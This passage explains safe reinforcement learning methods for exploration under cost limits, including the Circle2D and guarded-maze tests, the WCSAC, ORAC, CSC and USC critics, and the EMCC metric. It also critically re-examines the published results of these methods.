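It is less clear whether the cautious agents stayed away because they overestimated the corridor's cost. Eckel and colleagues did not measure epistemic uncertainty or publish the critics' predictions for the corridor. The agents may have missed it because they get no reward for walking round the rim. If so, even a perfect cost critic would not have helped. An ensemble of cost critics could distinguish the two explanations. Unreliable cost estimates would be the more likely cause if the critics predicted a high cost in the corridor and disagreed widely about it, while the reward would be the problem if they correctly predicted a low cost.

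The maps also cover only level 1, and Eckel and colleagues picked the stretches of training that contributed most to their measure of prolonged violations, so the maps may not show typical behaviour. With only three seeds, a single run can change an average completely, as happened with SAC-Lag on level 1.

Zhang and colleagues also found conservative policies in their experiments, which used five seeds. In their navigation task, WCSAC had few violations but stayed at its starting position. A simulated four-legged robot trained with SAC-Lag learned to hold its starting pose, because falling over would have brought a penalty.

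### What an agent learns at the edge

Suppose an agent has recorded no cost at 14 and 15 units from the centre, and a cost of 1 at 2 and 3 units. Given these records, the edge of the disc could be anywhere between 3 and 14 units out. One step with no cost at 10.3 units and one with a cost of 1 at 9.8 would narrow that range to half a unit.

Samples far outside the disc or deep inside it only confirm that open ground has no cost and that the disc does. Zhang and colleagues point out that neural networks predict values poorly far from their training data, so a cost critic needs samples from both sides of the edge to locate it. Accuracy matters most at the edge if the best permitted policy runs along it, as in Circle2D. Steps just inside the disc incur some cost, but the agent needs only a few and can leave at once.

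A critic trained only on samples from the right side of the disc's edge could learn that everything within 10 units of the centre is costly, and so wrongly predict a cost for the corridor. An agent that keeps testing the edge as it walks round will find the opening.

This probably explains SAC-LB's result on level 1, since Eckel and colleagues found that it explored the edge and learned to walk along it. On levels 2 and 3, the same habit can lead the agent into a cutout before it reaches the corridor. The agent then learns accurately from edge samples what the disc is like near the cutout, but it still has to leave a good spot to find a better one.

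### Counting consecutive costly steps

The total cost can be the same for an agent that keeps touching the edge and one that stays in the disc. Eckel and colleagues therefore propose a measure called expected maximum consecutive cost steps (EMCC). For each episode, they divide the longest unbroken run of costly steps by the length of the episode. They take the highest value in each rollout, the batch of episodes the agent collects between updates, and average these values over the rollouts in one third of training.

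Take two episodes of ten steps with these costs:

0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 0

0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0

Both have a total cost of 4. The longest run is one step in the first and four steps in the second, so their values are 0.1 and 0.4. A rollout that contains both has a value of 0.4. In their tests, Eckel and colleagues averaged only the worst tenth of rollouts, as in a CVaR.

On level 3, CPO and WCSAC both incurred cost on 11 per cent of training steps overall, but in the last third of training CPO's EMCC was 0.20 and WCSAC's was 0.50. WCSAC therefore spent about 25 steps in a row in the disc in its worst rollouts, although its final policy incurred almost no cost. On level 2, SAC-LB's late EMCC was 0.57, so its exploration went beyond brief contact with the edge, even though its final policy incurred no cost.

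The comparison between algorithms is not quite even. The on-policy algorithms collected ten episodes per rollout and the off-policy ones only one, so the same behaviour gives an on-policy algorithm a higher value. EMCC also does not measure depth, so 20 steps just inside the rim count the same as 20 steps at the centre.

A policy that always breaks the limit can also have a low EMCC. TRPO-Lag had the lowest late EMCC values on levels 1 to 3 because it crossed the disc by a short route. Its value of 0.18 on level 2 means nine costly steps out of 50, the same nine as in its final policy. Eckel and colleagues therefore recommend reading EMCC together with the average cost. If both hardly change and the cost stays above the limit, the agent has probably stopped exploring.

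SAC-LB succeeded on level 1 but incurred a cost on 11 per cent of its million training steps, compared with 7 per cent for WCSAC, a difference of about 40,000 steps. The cost limit of 5 per 50-step episode corresponds to 10 per cent of steps, so SAC-LB slightly exceeded the limit on average over training, while WCSAC stayed below it but did not find the corridor.

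## The guarded maze, where a risk-averse agent takes neither path

In Circle2D, a step inside the disc has the same cost on every visit. In the guarded maze, one route has a low cost on most trips and a high cost on a few, so the agent also has to learn how much the cost varies. *Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* (Greenberg, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, 2022) introduced the maze. McCarthy and colleagues adapted it to a cost that is separate from the reward, and found that a risk-averse agent often failed to reach the goal even though a route within the cost limit was available.

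### Two paths to the goal

The agent starts at a random point in the lower left quarter of a grid and has to reach a goal block. It observes only its own position. It receives a reward of −1 for each of the first 32 steps and nothing for later steps. Reaching the goal gives a reward of 16 and ends the episode, which otherwise stops after 100 steps. An agent that never reaches the goal earns −32 in total. Even a very slow agent that reaches it earns 16 − 32 = −16, so taking any route to the goal earns at least 16 more than never arriving.

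The short path leads through a red block. At the start of each episode, the simulation places a guard there with probability p, but the agent cannot see whether the guard is present. Crossing the red block costs 2 without a guard and 20 with one. The long path leads through a pink block that always costs 4. The limit on the CVaR of the worst 5 per cent of outcomes is 5.

The mean cost of the short path is 2 + 18p, which is 4.7 for p = 0.15 and 3.8 for p = 0.10. Both means are within the limit, and at p = 0.10 the short path has a lower mean cost than the long one. But a guard appears in more than 5 per cent of episodes in both cases, so the worst 5 per cent all include a guard and the CVaR is 20. The long path has a mean and a CVaR of 4, so it is the only path to the goal that satisfies the risk limit.

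Limiting the mean cost and limiting the CVaR lead to different choices over a wide range of guard probabilities. The short path's mean cost reaches 5 at p = 1/6, but its CVaR reaches 5 at p = 1/120, because for small p the worst 5 per cent of crossings include some unguarded ones and have an average cost of 2 + 360p. Between these two values of p, an agent that limits the mean should take the short path and an agent that limits the CVaR should take the long one.

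A third way to comply is to take neither path, which incurs no cost. McCarthy and colleagues found that some of their risk-averse agents did this.

### A limit on the worst outcomes

Those agents used WCSAC (Worst-Case Soft Actor Critic), one of the algorithms in the circle test. Yang, Simão and colleagues (2021), in *WCSAC*, started from SAC-Lag and replaced its cost critic with one that predicts a distribution. Their first version assumes a normal distribution with mean Q_C and variance V_C, for which

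CVaR = Q_C + (φ(Φ⁻¹(α)) / α) × √V_C.

Here α is the fraction of worst outcomes, and φ and Φ are the density and the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. For α = 0.05, the factor in front of the root is about 2.06. The short path with p = 0.10 has a mean of 3.8 and a standard deviation of 5.4, so the formula gives 14.9 instead of the true value of 20. The normal curve fits badly because the cost takes only two values. The journal version, *Safety-constrained reinforcement learning with a distributional safety critic* (Yang, Simão and colleagues, 2022), adds a critic that predicts quantiles and does not assume a normal distribution. McCarthy and colleagues used this kind of critic in the maze.

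The policy favours actions with a high value of Q_R − λ × CVaR, plus SAC's usual bonus for randomness. Because λ responds to the estimated CVaR, an error in the critic also distorts λ. *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* (2026) warns that if the critic underestimates the tail early in training, the penalty stays too small and the agent exceeds the cost limit. Yang and colleagues saw something like this with the normal-curve critic in two simulated navigation tasks, where λ settled at a small value while the true cost stayed far above the limit. Overestimating the tail raises λ.

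WCSAC can also be more cautious than its limit requires. In one of the navigation tasks, the quantile version earned a reward of 15.5 when the limit applied to the mean cost and 9.2 when it applied to the worst half of outcomes. In the second case, the average cost in the worst half was 22.6, below the limit of 25. In a simpler game, the gap between the actual CVaR and the limit grew as α shrank. Yang and colleagues suspect that quantile critics predict the shape of a distribution less accurately than its mean.

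### Aversion to risk and aversion to the unknown

A risk-averse agent avoids a path whose cost varies, however often it has taken it, while an agent averse to the unknown avoids any path it has rarely taken, even one with a fixed cost. After a thousand trips along each path of the maze, the short path would still have a CVaR of 20, and a risk-averse agent would be right to avoid it. The long path would have a known cost of 4, and neither kind of agent would have a reason to avoid it.

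WCSAC is designed only for risk. Yang and colleagues define its limit in terms of the randomness of the environment and the policy, and leave epistemic uncertainty to future work. The cost of the long path doesn't vary, so a WCSAC agent with accurate estimates would take it. McCarthy and colleagues conclude that the agent overestimates that cost and therefore explores too little.

A single distributional critic can fail to separate the two attitudes, as can a CVaR computed from an ensemble. If a critic with little training predicts costs spread between 0 and 20 for the pink block, the worst 5 per cent are close to 20, and WCSAC treats the block almost as if a guard stood there.

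An agent's response to the unknown can be set separately from its response to variable costs. *Efficient Exploration via Epistemic-Risk-Seeking Policy Optimization* (O'Donoghue, 2023) values an uncertain reward with mean μ and epistemic variance σ² at μ + σ²/(2τ), so a smaller τ gives a larger bonus for uncertainty. With a mean of 10, a standard deviation of 4 and τ = 4, the value is 12. Once more data have cut the standard deviation to 1, it is about 10.1. O'Donoghue's agent has no cost limit, but the same idea would let a designer penalise variable costs while still encouraging the agent to try options whose costs are untested.

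McCarthy and colleagues do not compare the critic's predictions for the long path with its true cost of 4, so their diagnosis is an inference. Greenberg and colleagues had already described another way an agent can end up taking neither path. In their version of the maze, a guard appears with probability 0.2 and subtracts a random amount, 32 on average, from the reward. Their standard risk-averse agent learns only from the worst few per cent of episodes in each batch. In most of these, it met a guard or never reached the goal, so it doesn't learn from successful trips along the long path, a problem they call "blindness to success".

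Learning can stop altogether if the worst episodes all have the same return, because nothing then indicates which actions were better. In the original maze, up to 90 per cent of such an agent's episodes reached neither the goal nor the guard and had identical low returns. Greenberg and colleagues prove that the probability of escaping within n updates is at most

n × exp(−2N(β − α)²),

where N is the number of episodes per batch and β the share of episodes with the same worst return. With N = 400, α = 0.05 and β = 0.25, the probability of escaping within a million updates is below one in ten million. Their remedy is to train the agent on all episodes at first and narrow the selection to the worst ones gradually, so that it learns to reach the goal before it learns caution.

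The proof does not carry over to WCSAC, which applies CVaR only to cost and learns about reward from all its stored experience. But WCSAC still has to reach the goal before it can learn from a success. If the agent doesn't reach the goal, its total reward is −32 wherever it goes, so WCSAC could miss the permitted route even with correct cost estimates, as in Circle2D.

### Optimistic Actor-Critic

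McCarthy and colleagues call their method Optimistic Risk-averse Actor Critic (ORAC). It builds on Optimistic Actor-Critic (OAC), an algorithm without a cost limit. Ciosek, Loftin and colleagues designed OAC to correct a fault in SAC and presented it in *Better Exploration with Optimistic Actor-Critic* (2019).

SAC trains two reward critics and uses the smaller prediction, which protects it from overestimating reward. But where data are scarce, the smaller prediction can peak in the wrong place. The policy then concentrates on that peak and rarely tries the actions that would reveal the mistake. Ciosek and colleagues call this "pessimistic underexploration". This aversion to the unknown has nothing to do with safety. They also point out that SAC adds random noise equally in all directions, so about half its trials go back towards actions that earlier policies explored.

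OAC explores with a second policy that has the same noise as the first but a shifted mean. It computes an optimistic reward estimate, μ + βσ, where μ is the average of the two critics and σ is half the difference between them. It then moves the mean action in the direction that increases this estimate, up to a bound δ on the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two policies, a measure of how much their probability distributions differ. For a one-dimensional action, the shift is √(2δ) standard deviations. The bound makes disastrous actions less likely and keeps the agent where a linear approximation of the optimistic estimate is accurate.

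On a simulated humanoid, the hardest of their tasks, Ciosek and colleagues measured a return of 5,033 ± 147 for OAC and 4,586 ± 117 for SAC (90 per cent confidence intervals). The results on four simpler tasks ranged from a modest gain to no clear difference. They also tested a version that shifted the mean towards the pessimistic estimate. It did worse on the humanoid but about as well or only slightly worse on the simpler tasks, so optimism itself contributed little on those. *Off-policy Reinforcement Learning with Optimistic Exploration and Distribution Correction* (2021) argues that the bound keeps exploration too close to a cautiously trained policy, and removes the bound.

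### ORAC step by step

ORAC applies the same idea to reward and cost together. In an invented example, the agent is near the pink block and has made few trips through it. Here λ is 3, the limit is 5, and there are two cost critics, as in the maze experiments. Each critic predicts 32 quantiles of the future cost, and for simplicity the two highest stand for the worst outcomes. One critic predicts 8 and 10 for these, and the other predicts 4 and 6.

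ORAC first lowers each quantile separately:

q̂_k = μ_k − β_C σ_k,

where μ_k and σ_k are the mean and the spread of the critics' predictions for quantile k. The means are 6 and 8 and the spread is 2 in both cases. With β_C = 2, the setting for the maze, the lowered quantiles are 2 and 4. Next, ORAC averages them to obtain an optimistic CVaR, here 3. Without the margin it would be 7, and the long path would seem to break the limit.

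After many crossings of the red block, both critics might predict 20 for both quantiles. The spread is then zero, so the optimistic CVaR stays at 20. The margin reduces the agent's aversion to the unknown but not its aversion to risk, provided that the critics disagree where data are scarce.

For reward, ORAC uses the same upper bound as OAC, with a margin β_R of 3 in the maze. If the reward critics predict −12 and −8, the mean is −10, the spread is 2 and the optimistic estimate is −10 + 3 × 2 = −4.

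The next step adjusts the price of cost for exploration:

λ̄ = max(0, λ − (d − Q̂_C)),

where Q̂_C is the optimistic CVaR. At the pink block, λ̄ is 3 − (5 − 3) = 1, so cost matters less than usual and the agent can pursue reward. At the red block, λ̄ is 3 − (5 − 20) = 18. The formula subtracts an amount of cost from a price, so its effect depends on the units. If every cost and the limit were ten times as large, the adjustment would also be ten times as large, although λ would have to be ten times smaller to have the same effect on the policy.

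Finally, ORAC shifts the current mean action in the direction in which Q̂_R − λ̄Q̂_C rises fastest. OAC uses √(2δ) for the length of this shift, while McCarthy and colleagues use δ and reduce it from 4 to 0 over training. For a one-dimensional action, the first shifts are therefore four standard deviations long, and the learned policy would sample an action at least that far in the same direction about once in 30,000 draws. The formula divides by the size of the slope, so the shift is just as long where the estimates hardly favour one direction.

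The agent draws its action around the shifted mean, with the usual noise, and stores the result. The learned policy and λ then train on the stored data as in WCSAC.

### How often the agents found the long path

McCarthy and colleagues trained each agent for 500,000 steps with ten seeds at each guard probability. SAC-Lag, which limits only the mean cost, took the short path in every run.

| Guard probability | Agent | Runs that found the long path | Average steps needed, with failures counted as 500,000 |
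|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | WCSAC | 60% | 308,000 |
| 0.15 | ORAC | 100% | 230,000 |
| 0.10 | WCSAC | 30% | 425,000 |
| 0.10 | ORAC | 80% | 263,000 |

With ten runs per agent, neither comparison is conclusive by itself. If the two agents were equally good, a difference at least this large would occur by chance about 9 per cent of the time at 0.15 and 7 per cent at 0.10 (Fisher's exact test). For both settings together, that probability is about 0.4 per cent, so ORAC very probably found the long path more often.

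The evidence that ORAC is faster is weaker. At 0.15, WCSAC's higher average comes entirely from its four failed runs, which account for 2,000,000 of its 3,080,000 total steps. Its six successful runs averaged 180,000 steps, fewer than ORAC's 230,000. At 0.10, the same calculation gives 250,000 steps for WCSAC's three successes and about 204,000 for ORAC's eight. WCSAC may have succeeded only with the easier seeds, which would lower its averages for successful runs.

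Both agents did worse when the guard was rarer, although the long path was unchanged, possibly because a rare guard makes the short path look acceptable for longer. The probability of meeting no guard in 20 crossings is about 4 per cent at p = 0.15 and 12 per cent at p = 0.10. By the time the critic has learned about the high cost, the policy may have become too narrow to find another route. That would be a failure of exploration, but it could happen even if the critic didn't overestimate the cost of the long path. The published success rates do not separate failed runs that took the short path from those that took neither path.

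McCarthy and colleagues also added a reward of 1 in the upper right corner of the maze, because agents in early experiments got stuck there and did not explore the long path enough. The agent presumably receives this bonus only once per episode, since otherwise it would earn more reward by waiting in the corner than by reaching the goal. Every agent could receive the bonus, so it doesn't obviously favour ORAC, but the 100 per cent success rate reflects optimism and the bonus together. The need for a bonus also suggests that the original reward gave too little guidance, whatever the agents' cost estimates were.

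### Navigation and a building's power supply

Outside the maze, the advantage is smaller. McCarthy and colleagues tested ORAC on two navigation tasks from Safety-Gymnasium. In PointGoal1, a robot has to reach a goal while avoiding fixed obstacles, and in PointButton1 it has to press the right button while some obstacles move. In CityLearn, a simulation of building energy use, the agent controls a building's temperature for a month and has to keep enough energy in a battery for random power cuts, whose timing it cannot influence.

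The version of WCSAC used in the maze exceeded the limit on both navigation tasks, so for all three tasks McCarthy and colleagues switched WCSAC and ORAC to another CVaR calculation, which had failed to find the solution in the maze. The table therefore reports results for the same exploration method as in the maze, but with a different risk estimate. All figures are averages over ten seeds.

| Task and worst fraction under the limit | Limit | WCSAC: reward | ORAC: reward | WCSAC: CVaR | ORAC: CVaR |
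|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal1, half | 10 | 33.8 ± 0.5 | 34.2 ± 1.2 | 8.7 ± 2.0 | 8.9 ± 1.5 |
| PointGoal1, quarter | 10 | 32.1 ± 1.3 | 32.8 ± 2.4 | 10.6 ± 5.4 | 10.0 ± 2.9 |
| PointButton1, half | 10 | 14.2 ± 3.5 | 13.9 ± 2.7 | 11.9 ± 2.8 | 9.6 ± 3.5 |
| PointButton1, quarter | 10 | 10.1 ± 3.7 | 11.2 ± 3.1 | 11.4 ± 2.8 | 12.7 ± 4.7 |
| CityLearn, 5 per cent | 720 | −1,417.6 ± 118.9 | −1,299.3 ± 57.4 | 699.7 ± 38.7 | 702.8 ± 25.9 |

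McCarthy and colleagues do not define the ± figures. If they are standard deviations across seeds, all four reward differences on the navigation tasks are well within noise, at about one standard error or less. This includes the gain from 10.1 to 11.2 on PointButton1, which they call significant. The clearest safety improvement is the drop in CVaR from 11.9 to 9.6 on the same task, but at about 1.6 standard errors it could also be due to chance.

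CityLearn gives better support. On the same assumption, the difference in reward is about 2.8 standard errors, and both agents stay within the cost limit. During power cuts, ORAC also reduced the share of time that the temperature was outside the comfort band from 0.70 to 0.65. If the ± figures are standard errors, however, even the gain in reward could be noise. SAC-Lag earned a far higher reward than either (−605.9), but its mean cost of 772.6 exceeded the limit.

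The margins are another weak point, because McCarthy and colleagues set β_C and β_R by hand and used different values for the maze than for the other tasks. They compared five combinations on PointButton1, with the limit on the worst half. Only the published combination kept the CVaR below 10, and the other four gave values between 10.3 and 14.3. Those four were run with only four seeds each, so some of the differences are probably due to chance, but a designer couldn't count on the same margins working on a new task.

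The number of cost critics also changed the results without a clear pattern. With three critics, ORAC's CVaR on that task was worse than WCSAC's, at 14.6 against 10.8. With eight critics and the limit on the worst quarter, ORAC did much better than WCSAC, with a reward of 12.7 against 6.7 and a CVaR of 8.2 against 12.0. None of these tests set the margins to zero while keeping the shifted mean, so they can't show how much of any gain comes from optimism about uncertain estimates. Ciosek and colleagues addressed that question with their pessimistic version of OAC.

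ORAC does not guarantee safety during training. It incurred less cost than WCSAC early in PointGoal1, but the maze results do not include the cost of training. As a next step, McCarthy and colleagues propose an exploration policy that switches between optimism and caution depending on whether the agent is within its limit.

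## Cost maps that mark the unknown as dangerous

ORAC lowers the estimated cost of unfamiliar actions so that the agent will try them. Where one accident could wreck the robot, a designer may prefer the opposite and train the critic to overestimate the cost of anything unfamiliar. Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues (2020) proposed such a critic, the Conservative Safety Critic (CSC), in *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration*. Their cost is 1 for a catastrophic failure, which ends the episode, and 0 for everything else, so the critic predicts a probability of failure. A policy's probability of failure may not exceed the limit, χ.

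### A critic trained to overestimate

To an ordinary critic's loss, the squared gap between its prediction and the target c + γQ_C(s′, a′), CSC adds a second term:

α × (mean Q_C of stored actions − mean Q_C of the policy's actions) + ½ × mean of (Q_C(s, a) − target)²,

where α sets the strength of the added term. Both of its means use states from stored experience. The first takes the actions that the agent took there, and the second takes actions that the current policy would choose. Training therefore pushes predictions down for stored actions and up for the policy's actions. If an action is common in both groups, the two pushes roughly cancel. If the policy favours an action that the data lack, only the upward push remains.

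For a critic with a separate entry for every state and action, the loss is smallest at

Q_C(s, a) = target + α(π(a|s)/β(a|s) − 1),

where π(a|s) is the probability that the policy chooses the action and β(a|s) is the action's share of the stored data in that state. Take α = 0.1 and an action that the policy chooses half the time but that makes up only a tenth of the data. Its prediction ends up 0.4 above the target. With the two shares swapped, it ends up 0.08 below. CSC thus overestimates the risk on average over the policy's actions, but not for every action.

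The formula uses the share of trips rather than their number, so one trip out of ten gives the same margin as 1,000 out of 10,000. More data therefore do not shrink the margin unless the designer also lowers α. In the corridor example, by contrast, the margins shrank in proportion to 1/√n.

The agent also uses the critic to screen its actions. It accepts an action only if Q_C is at most (1 − γ)(χ − V), where V is the failure rate in the previous round of episodes. Otherwise it draws again, up to 100 times. If no action passes, it takes the one with the lowest predicted cost. With γ = 0.99, χ = 0.03 and V = 0.01, the limit on Q_C is 0.0002. If V exceeds χ, the limit is negative and no action can pass.

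### What the guarantee requires

In return for this caution, Bharadhwaj and colleagues prove a bound on failures during training. With probability at least 1 − ω, the failure probability of each updated policy is at most

χ + ζ − Δ/(1 − γ) + √(2δ)γε_C/(1 − γ)².

Here ζ is the error in estimating the old policy's failure rate from N samples, and it is at most a constant times √(log(1/ω))/N. Δ is the critic's average overestimate, and δ is the largest Kullback–Leibler divergence allowed between successive policies. ε_C is the average effect of the new policy's actions on the probability of failure, in the state where that effect is largest. Δ has a minus sign, so the bound falls as the overestimate grows. If Δ is large enough to cancel ζ and the last term, the failure probability stays below χ.

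The proof needs a large α and small policy steps, but these requirements conflict. The overestimate comes from the difference between the policy and the data, so a policy that changes little needs a larger α to produce the same Δ. If the policy doesn't change in some state, no finite α satisfies the published condition. The proof also assumes that every action passes the screen, although the program carries out a failing action when it finds nothing better.

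The theorem's condition is also hard to meet. In the worst case, ε_C is 2. With γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.01, a common choice for updates of this type, Δ would then have to exceed 28, but the critic caps its predictions at 1. For such settings, the theorem shows which quantities matter but gives no usable figure.

The experiments are more encouraging. Bharadhwaj and colleagues tested CSC with four seeds per method on five simulated tasks, including navigating around traps, pushing a block with a robot arm and walking on four legs. They report up to 50 per cent fewer catastrophic failures than earlier safe-exploration methods, with similar or better reward. One rival method, which used an ensemble of critics to measure epistemic uncertainty, also came close to zero failures, but later in training.

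A stricter χ reduced failures but made reward grow more slowly. Even at χ = 0, the agents failed quite often early on because the untrained network made large errors. An agent that learns about danger only by failing has to fail a few times in any case.

### Five states in a row

Bethell, Gerasimou and colleagues (2026), in *Safe But Not Sorry*, object that CSC inflates cost across the whole map, including places the agent knows well. This blurs the boundary between dangerous and merely unfamiliar actions, and the policy loses the gradient that should steer it away from real hazards.

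The overestimation can spread to familiar places because the critic learns partly from its own predictions. If each step adds an average overestimate of m, the total approaches m/(1 − γ), or 20m at the γ = 0.95 that Bethell and colleagues used. The policy normally limits this spread by avoiding actions that look costly, but CSC raises the estimates for the actions the policy prefers.

The numbers in this example are invented. A robot can move to any of five neighbouring places. It knows the first two well, has hardly visited the next two, and has learned that the fifth is dangerous.

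| State | Experience | True cost | Conservative estimate | Uncertainty-weighted estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Many visits | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| 2 | Many visits | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| 3 | Few visits | 1 | 9 | 3 |
| 4 | Few visits | 1 | 9 | 4 |
| 5 | Known hazard | 10 | 10 | 10 |

The true cost jumps by 9 between states 4 and 5, at the edge of the hazard. The critic's conservative estimates rise by only 1 there. Their largest rise, of 4, is between states 2 and 3, at the edge of the robot's experience. The uncertainty-weighted estimates rise most at the edge of the hazard, by 6.

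Suppose the robot rules out any state with a predicted cost above 4. It keeps states 1 to 4 if it uses the uncertainty-weighted estimates, but it rules out every state if it uses the conservative ones, and falls back on state 1 or 2.

The policy responds to differences in cost, multiplied by λ. If states 1 and 2 bring a reward of 6 and state 3 brings 10, state 3 is the better choice as long as λ times its extra cost is below 4. This holds for λ up to 4 with the true costs, up to 1 with the conservative estimates, and up to about 1.33 with the uncertainty-weighted ones. At λ = 2, the robot would wrongly reject state 3 with either set of estimates, so weighting the caution by uncertainty solves only part of the problem.

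Bethell and colleagues argue that when λ is high, the conservative critic marks nearly all actions as unsafe and learning stalls. In their own algorithm, λ follows the cost that the agent actually incurs, so inflated predictions do not raise it directly. Once the robot keeps to states 1 and 2 and incurs no cost, λ falls, and the policy may favour state 3 again. But the screen still rejects state 3 at its predicted cost of 9, so the robot makes no new visit that could correct the estimate.

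### Caution in proportion to uncertainty

The Uncertain Safety Critic (USC) of Bethell and colleagues keeps the overestimate but tries to confine it to places that are both uncertain and costly. It works with graded costs instead of a yes-or-no failure. For each stored sample it computes an uncertainty score from the critic's parameters:

u(s, a) = g(s, a) × (Σᵢ g(sᵢ, aᵢ)ᵀg(sᵢ, aᵢ) + κI)⁻¹ × g(s, a)ᵀ.

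The row vector g lists how much the prediction would change if each parameter changed slightly. The sum runs over the current training batch, I is the identity matrix, and κ is a tiny constant that keeps the matrix invertible. If many samples in the batch depend on the same parameters as the prediction, the batch constrains those parameters tightly and u is small. In a critic with one parameter for each state and action, u is almost exactly 1/n for a pair that occurs n times in the batch, so a pair that occurs ten times scores about 0.1.

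For a neural network, the formula applied literally would give nearly every sample in the batch a score close to 1, the maximum for those samples. This is because the network has tens of thousands of parameters for a batch of only 64, and each sample depends on its own mixture of them. Bethell and colleagues nevertheless show that prediction errors rise almost steadily with the score, so either their program simplifies the formula or the comparison includes samples from outside the batch.

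The score then becomes a weight, ũ = log(1 + u), which USC doubles if the predicted cost is above the batch average. A familiar, cheap sample with u = 0.1 has a weight of about 0.1, and an unfamiliar, costly one with u = 1 has a weight of about 1.4. This weight multiplies the conservative term in the loss:

ũ(s, a) × [log Σ exp(z(s, a′)) − z(s, a)],

where z is the predicted cost minus the batch mean, divided by the batch's standard deviation. The sum runs over random actions a′ from the whole range of possible actions, and its logarithm is a smooth version of the largest value among them. A policy that has learned to avoid danger would rarely propose the dangerous actions, which is why USC draws the alternatives at random.

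The sign of the conservative term in the published USC loss is probably a misprint. The loss adds this term to a quantity that training minimises, which would lower the predicted cost of random actions, but the text describes the opposite effect and CSC gives its corresponding term the opposite sign. If the code does use the printed sign, USC is optimistic about untested actions, and its good results would be evidence for optimism instead of better-placed caution.

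The weight also depends on the stored action, although the penalty is meant to raise the cost estimates of the alternatives. If the robot has often driven straight on at some point and never turned left there, driving straight has a low weight, so the penalty adds little to the estimated cost of turning left, even if that turn leads down a staircase.

### Borrowing costs from the neighbours

Weighting does not reduce the uncertainty. Bethell and colleagues acknowledge that a place with few data could stay over-penalised permanently, so they add a refinement step to stop the agent from avoiding areas that may hold local or global optima. After each update, USC picks the most uncertain samples in the batch and finds the K nearest confident samples to each. It averages the costs of those confident samples, with weights inversely proportional to distance, and trains the critic towards the average.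 Another penalty discourages large changes in any one update.

This step pairs a real state and action with a synthetic target cost. In the row of five, the three well-known states can serve as neighbours. State 3 is 1 away from state 2 and 2 away from states 1 and 5, so the weights are 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25 and the target is 2.5. This is slightly closer to the true cost of 1 than the previous estimate of 3. Because state 4 is next to the hazard, the same calculation gives it a target of about 5.5, which is worse than the previous estimate of 4 and would now make state 4 fail the screen.

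Interpolation assumes that cost changes smoothly from place to place, so it goes badly wrong across a narrow hazard. If a cable runs across the floor and all the confident samples lie on either side of it, their costs are zero, so the target on the cable is also zero, even if the robot has recorded a collision at that exact spot. The reverse error occurs at a narrow gap between two hazards. All the neighbours there have high costs, so the gap looks closed, as the corridor in Circle2D might. The penalty on large changes slows such errors but doesn't reverse them if the same neighbours keep supplying the target.

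It is also unclear which cost USC averages. Bethell and colleagues use the same symbol for the neighbours' costs as for the cost of a single step, while the critic predicts the total cost over many steps. If the program averages single-step costs, refinement would lower the estimates almost everywhere, for a reason unrelated to uncertainty.

### What the headline figures measure

Bethell and colleagues tested USC on six simulated tasks, with five runs per method. In four tasks, a car drives to a goal or a button among hazards. In FetchReach, a robot arm moves to a target without moving too fast or too jerkily, and in HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner must keep to a speed limit. All methods build on deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG), which has no safety mechanism. The researchers also compared USC with CPO, with the method of Stooke and colleagues, and with RCPO, which subtracts a weighted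 cost from the reward. The table gives average reward and cost per episode during training.

| Task (limit) | DDPG | Ordinary critic | CSC | USC without refinement | USC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CarGoal1 (1) | 6.57, 1.05 | 6.60, 1.02 | 6.56, 1.03 | 6.56, 1.06 | 6.55, 0.96 |
| CarGoal2 (5) | 8.74, 5.36 | 7.54, 5.65 | 8.65, 5.28 | 8.74, 5.53 | 8.84, 5.05 |
| CarButton1 (5) | 6.20, 9.50 | 5.12, 5.96 | 5.48, 5.57 | 6.31, 6.37 | 6.38, 6.02 |
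| CarButton2 (5) | 7.51, 10.30 | 2.48, 4.04 | 6.45, 6.49 | 7.49, 8.02 | 7.69, 6.32 |
| FetchReach (5) | −4.36, 8.19 | 1.98, 3.18 | −1.53, 3.91 | 0.55, 3.34 | 3.92, 3.20 |
| HalfCheetah (0.1) | 5.71, 21.82 | 3.19, 0.32 | 4.13, 2.71 | 6.64, 0.62 | 3.76, 0.20 |

The headline claim is that USC reduces safety violations by about 40 per cent. In the three-page version for the AAMAS 2026 conference, Bethell and colleagues explain that this figure compares USC with plain DDPG on CarButton1. The cost on that task fell from 9.50 to 6.02, or 37 per cent, but was still above the limit of 5. CSC's cost there was lower. USC's average cost was within the limit on only two of the six tasks.

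The second headline figure, an 83 per cent lower gradient error, comes from CarGoal2 alone and compares USC with the ordinary critic. Gradient error is the mean squared difference between the slopes of the predicted and true cost maps, and it was 0.58 for the ordinary critic and 0.10 for USC. Because the differences are squared, the typical difference in slope was about 58 per cent smaller with USC. CSC had the largest error, 1.95, as expected from the flattening argument. However, a completely flat map would have an error equal to the mean square of the true slopes, which Bethell and colleagues do not report, so the 1.95 could reflect either a flat map or steep slopes in the wrong places.

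CSC was the best of the three on another measure from the same map, how well the critic separates hazardous from safe regions. Bethell and colleagues attribute this to uniform inflation. But adding the same amount everywhere doesn't change the difference between two regions, so their explanation fails if the measure is based on differences.

The rewards also fit the argument less well than expected. An overcautious critic should lead to less reward and less cost than an ordinary one, but CSC led to more reward on four tasks and more cost on four. The version tested differed slightly from the original CSC, which updated its policy in small steps and predicted failures instead of graded costs.

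On CarButton2, some agents did become safe but useless. In ten test runs, the final policies of the ordinary critic and of Stooke and colleagues' method incurred no cost but never pressed the right button. CSC succeeded in eight runs and USC in all ten, a difference that could easily be chance. USC's average cost in those runs was 13.6, nearly three times the limit.

Testing USC without refinement shows what each part of the method contributes. On the two button tasks, weighting alone raised reward well above CSC's but also raised cost. Adding refinement lowered the cost, from 8.02 to 6.32 on CarButton2, and changed reward on the four car tasks by 0.2 or less. Refinement therefore worked mainly as a safety measure in these tasks. If it had opened up good areas that the agent used to avoid, reward should have risen more clearly. Reward did rise clearly on FetchReach, but it fell from 6.64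 to 3.76 on HalfCheetah. USC also took up to twice as long to train as the other methods.

### Taking the most pessimistic critic

*Latent Q-Barrier Shielding for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* adds caution when the agent chooses an action and leaves the critics' training unchanged. The agent adapts to a new task from its recent history, without changing its parameters. A shield compares its ensemble's largest cost prediction for an action with what remains of the episode's cost limit. If the prediction exceeds the remainder by x, the shield multiplies the action's weight by e⁻ˣ.

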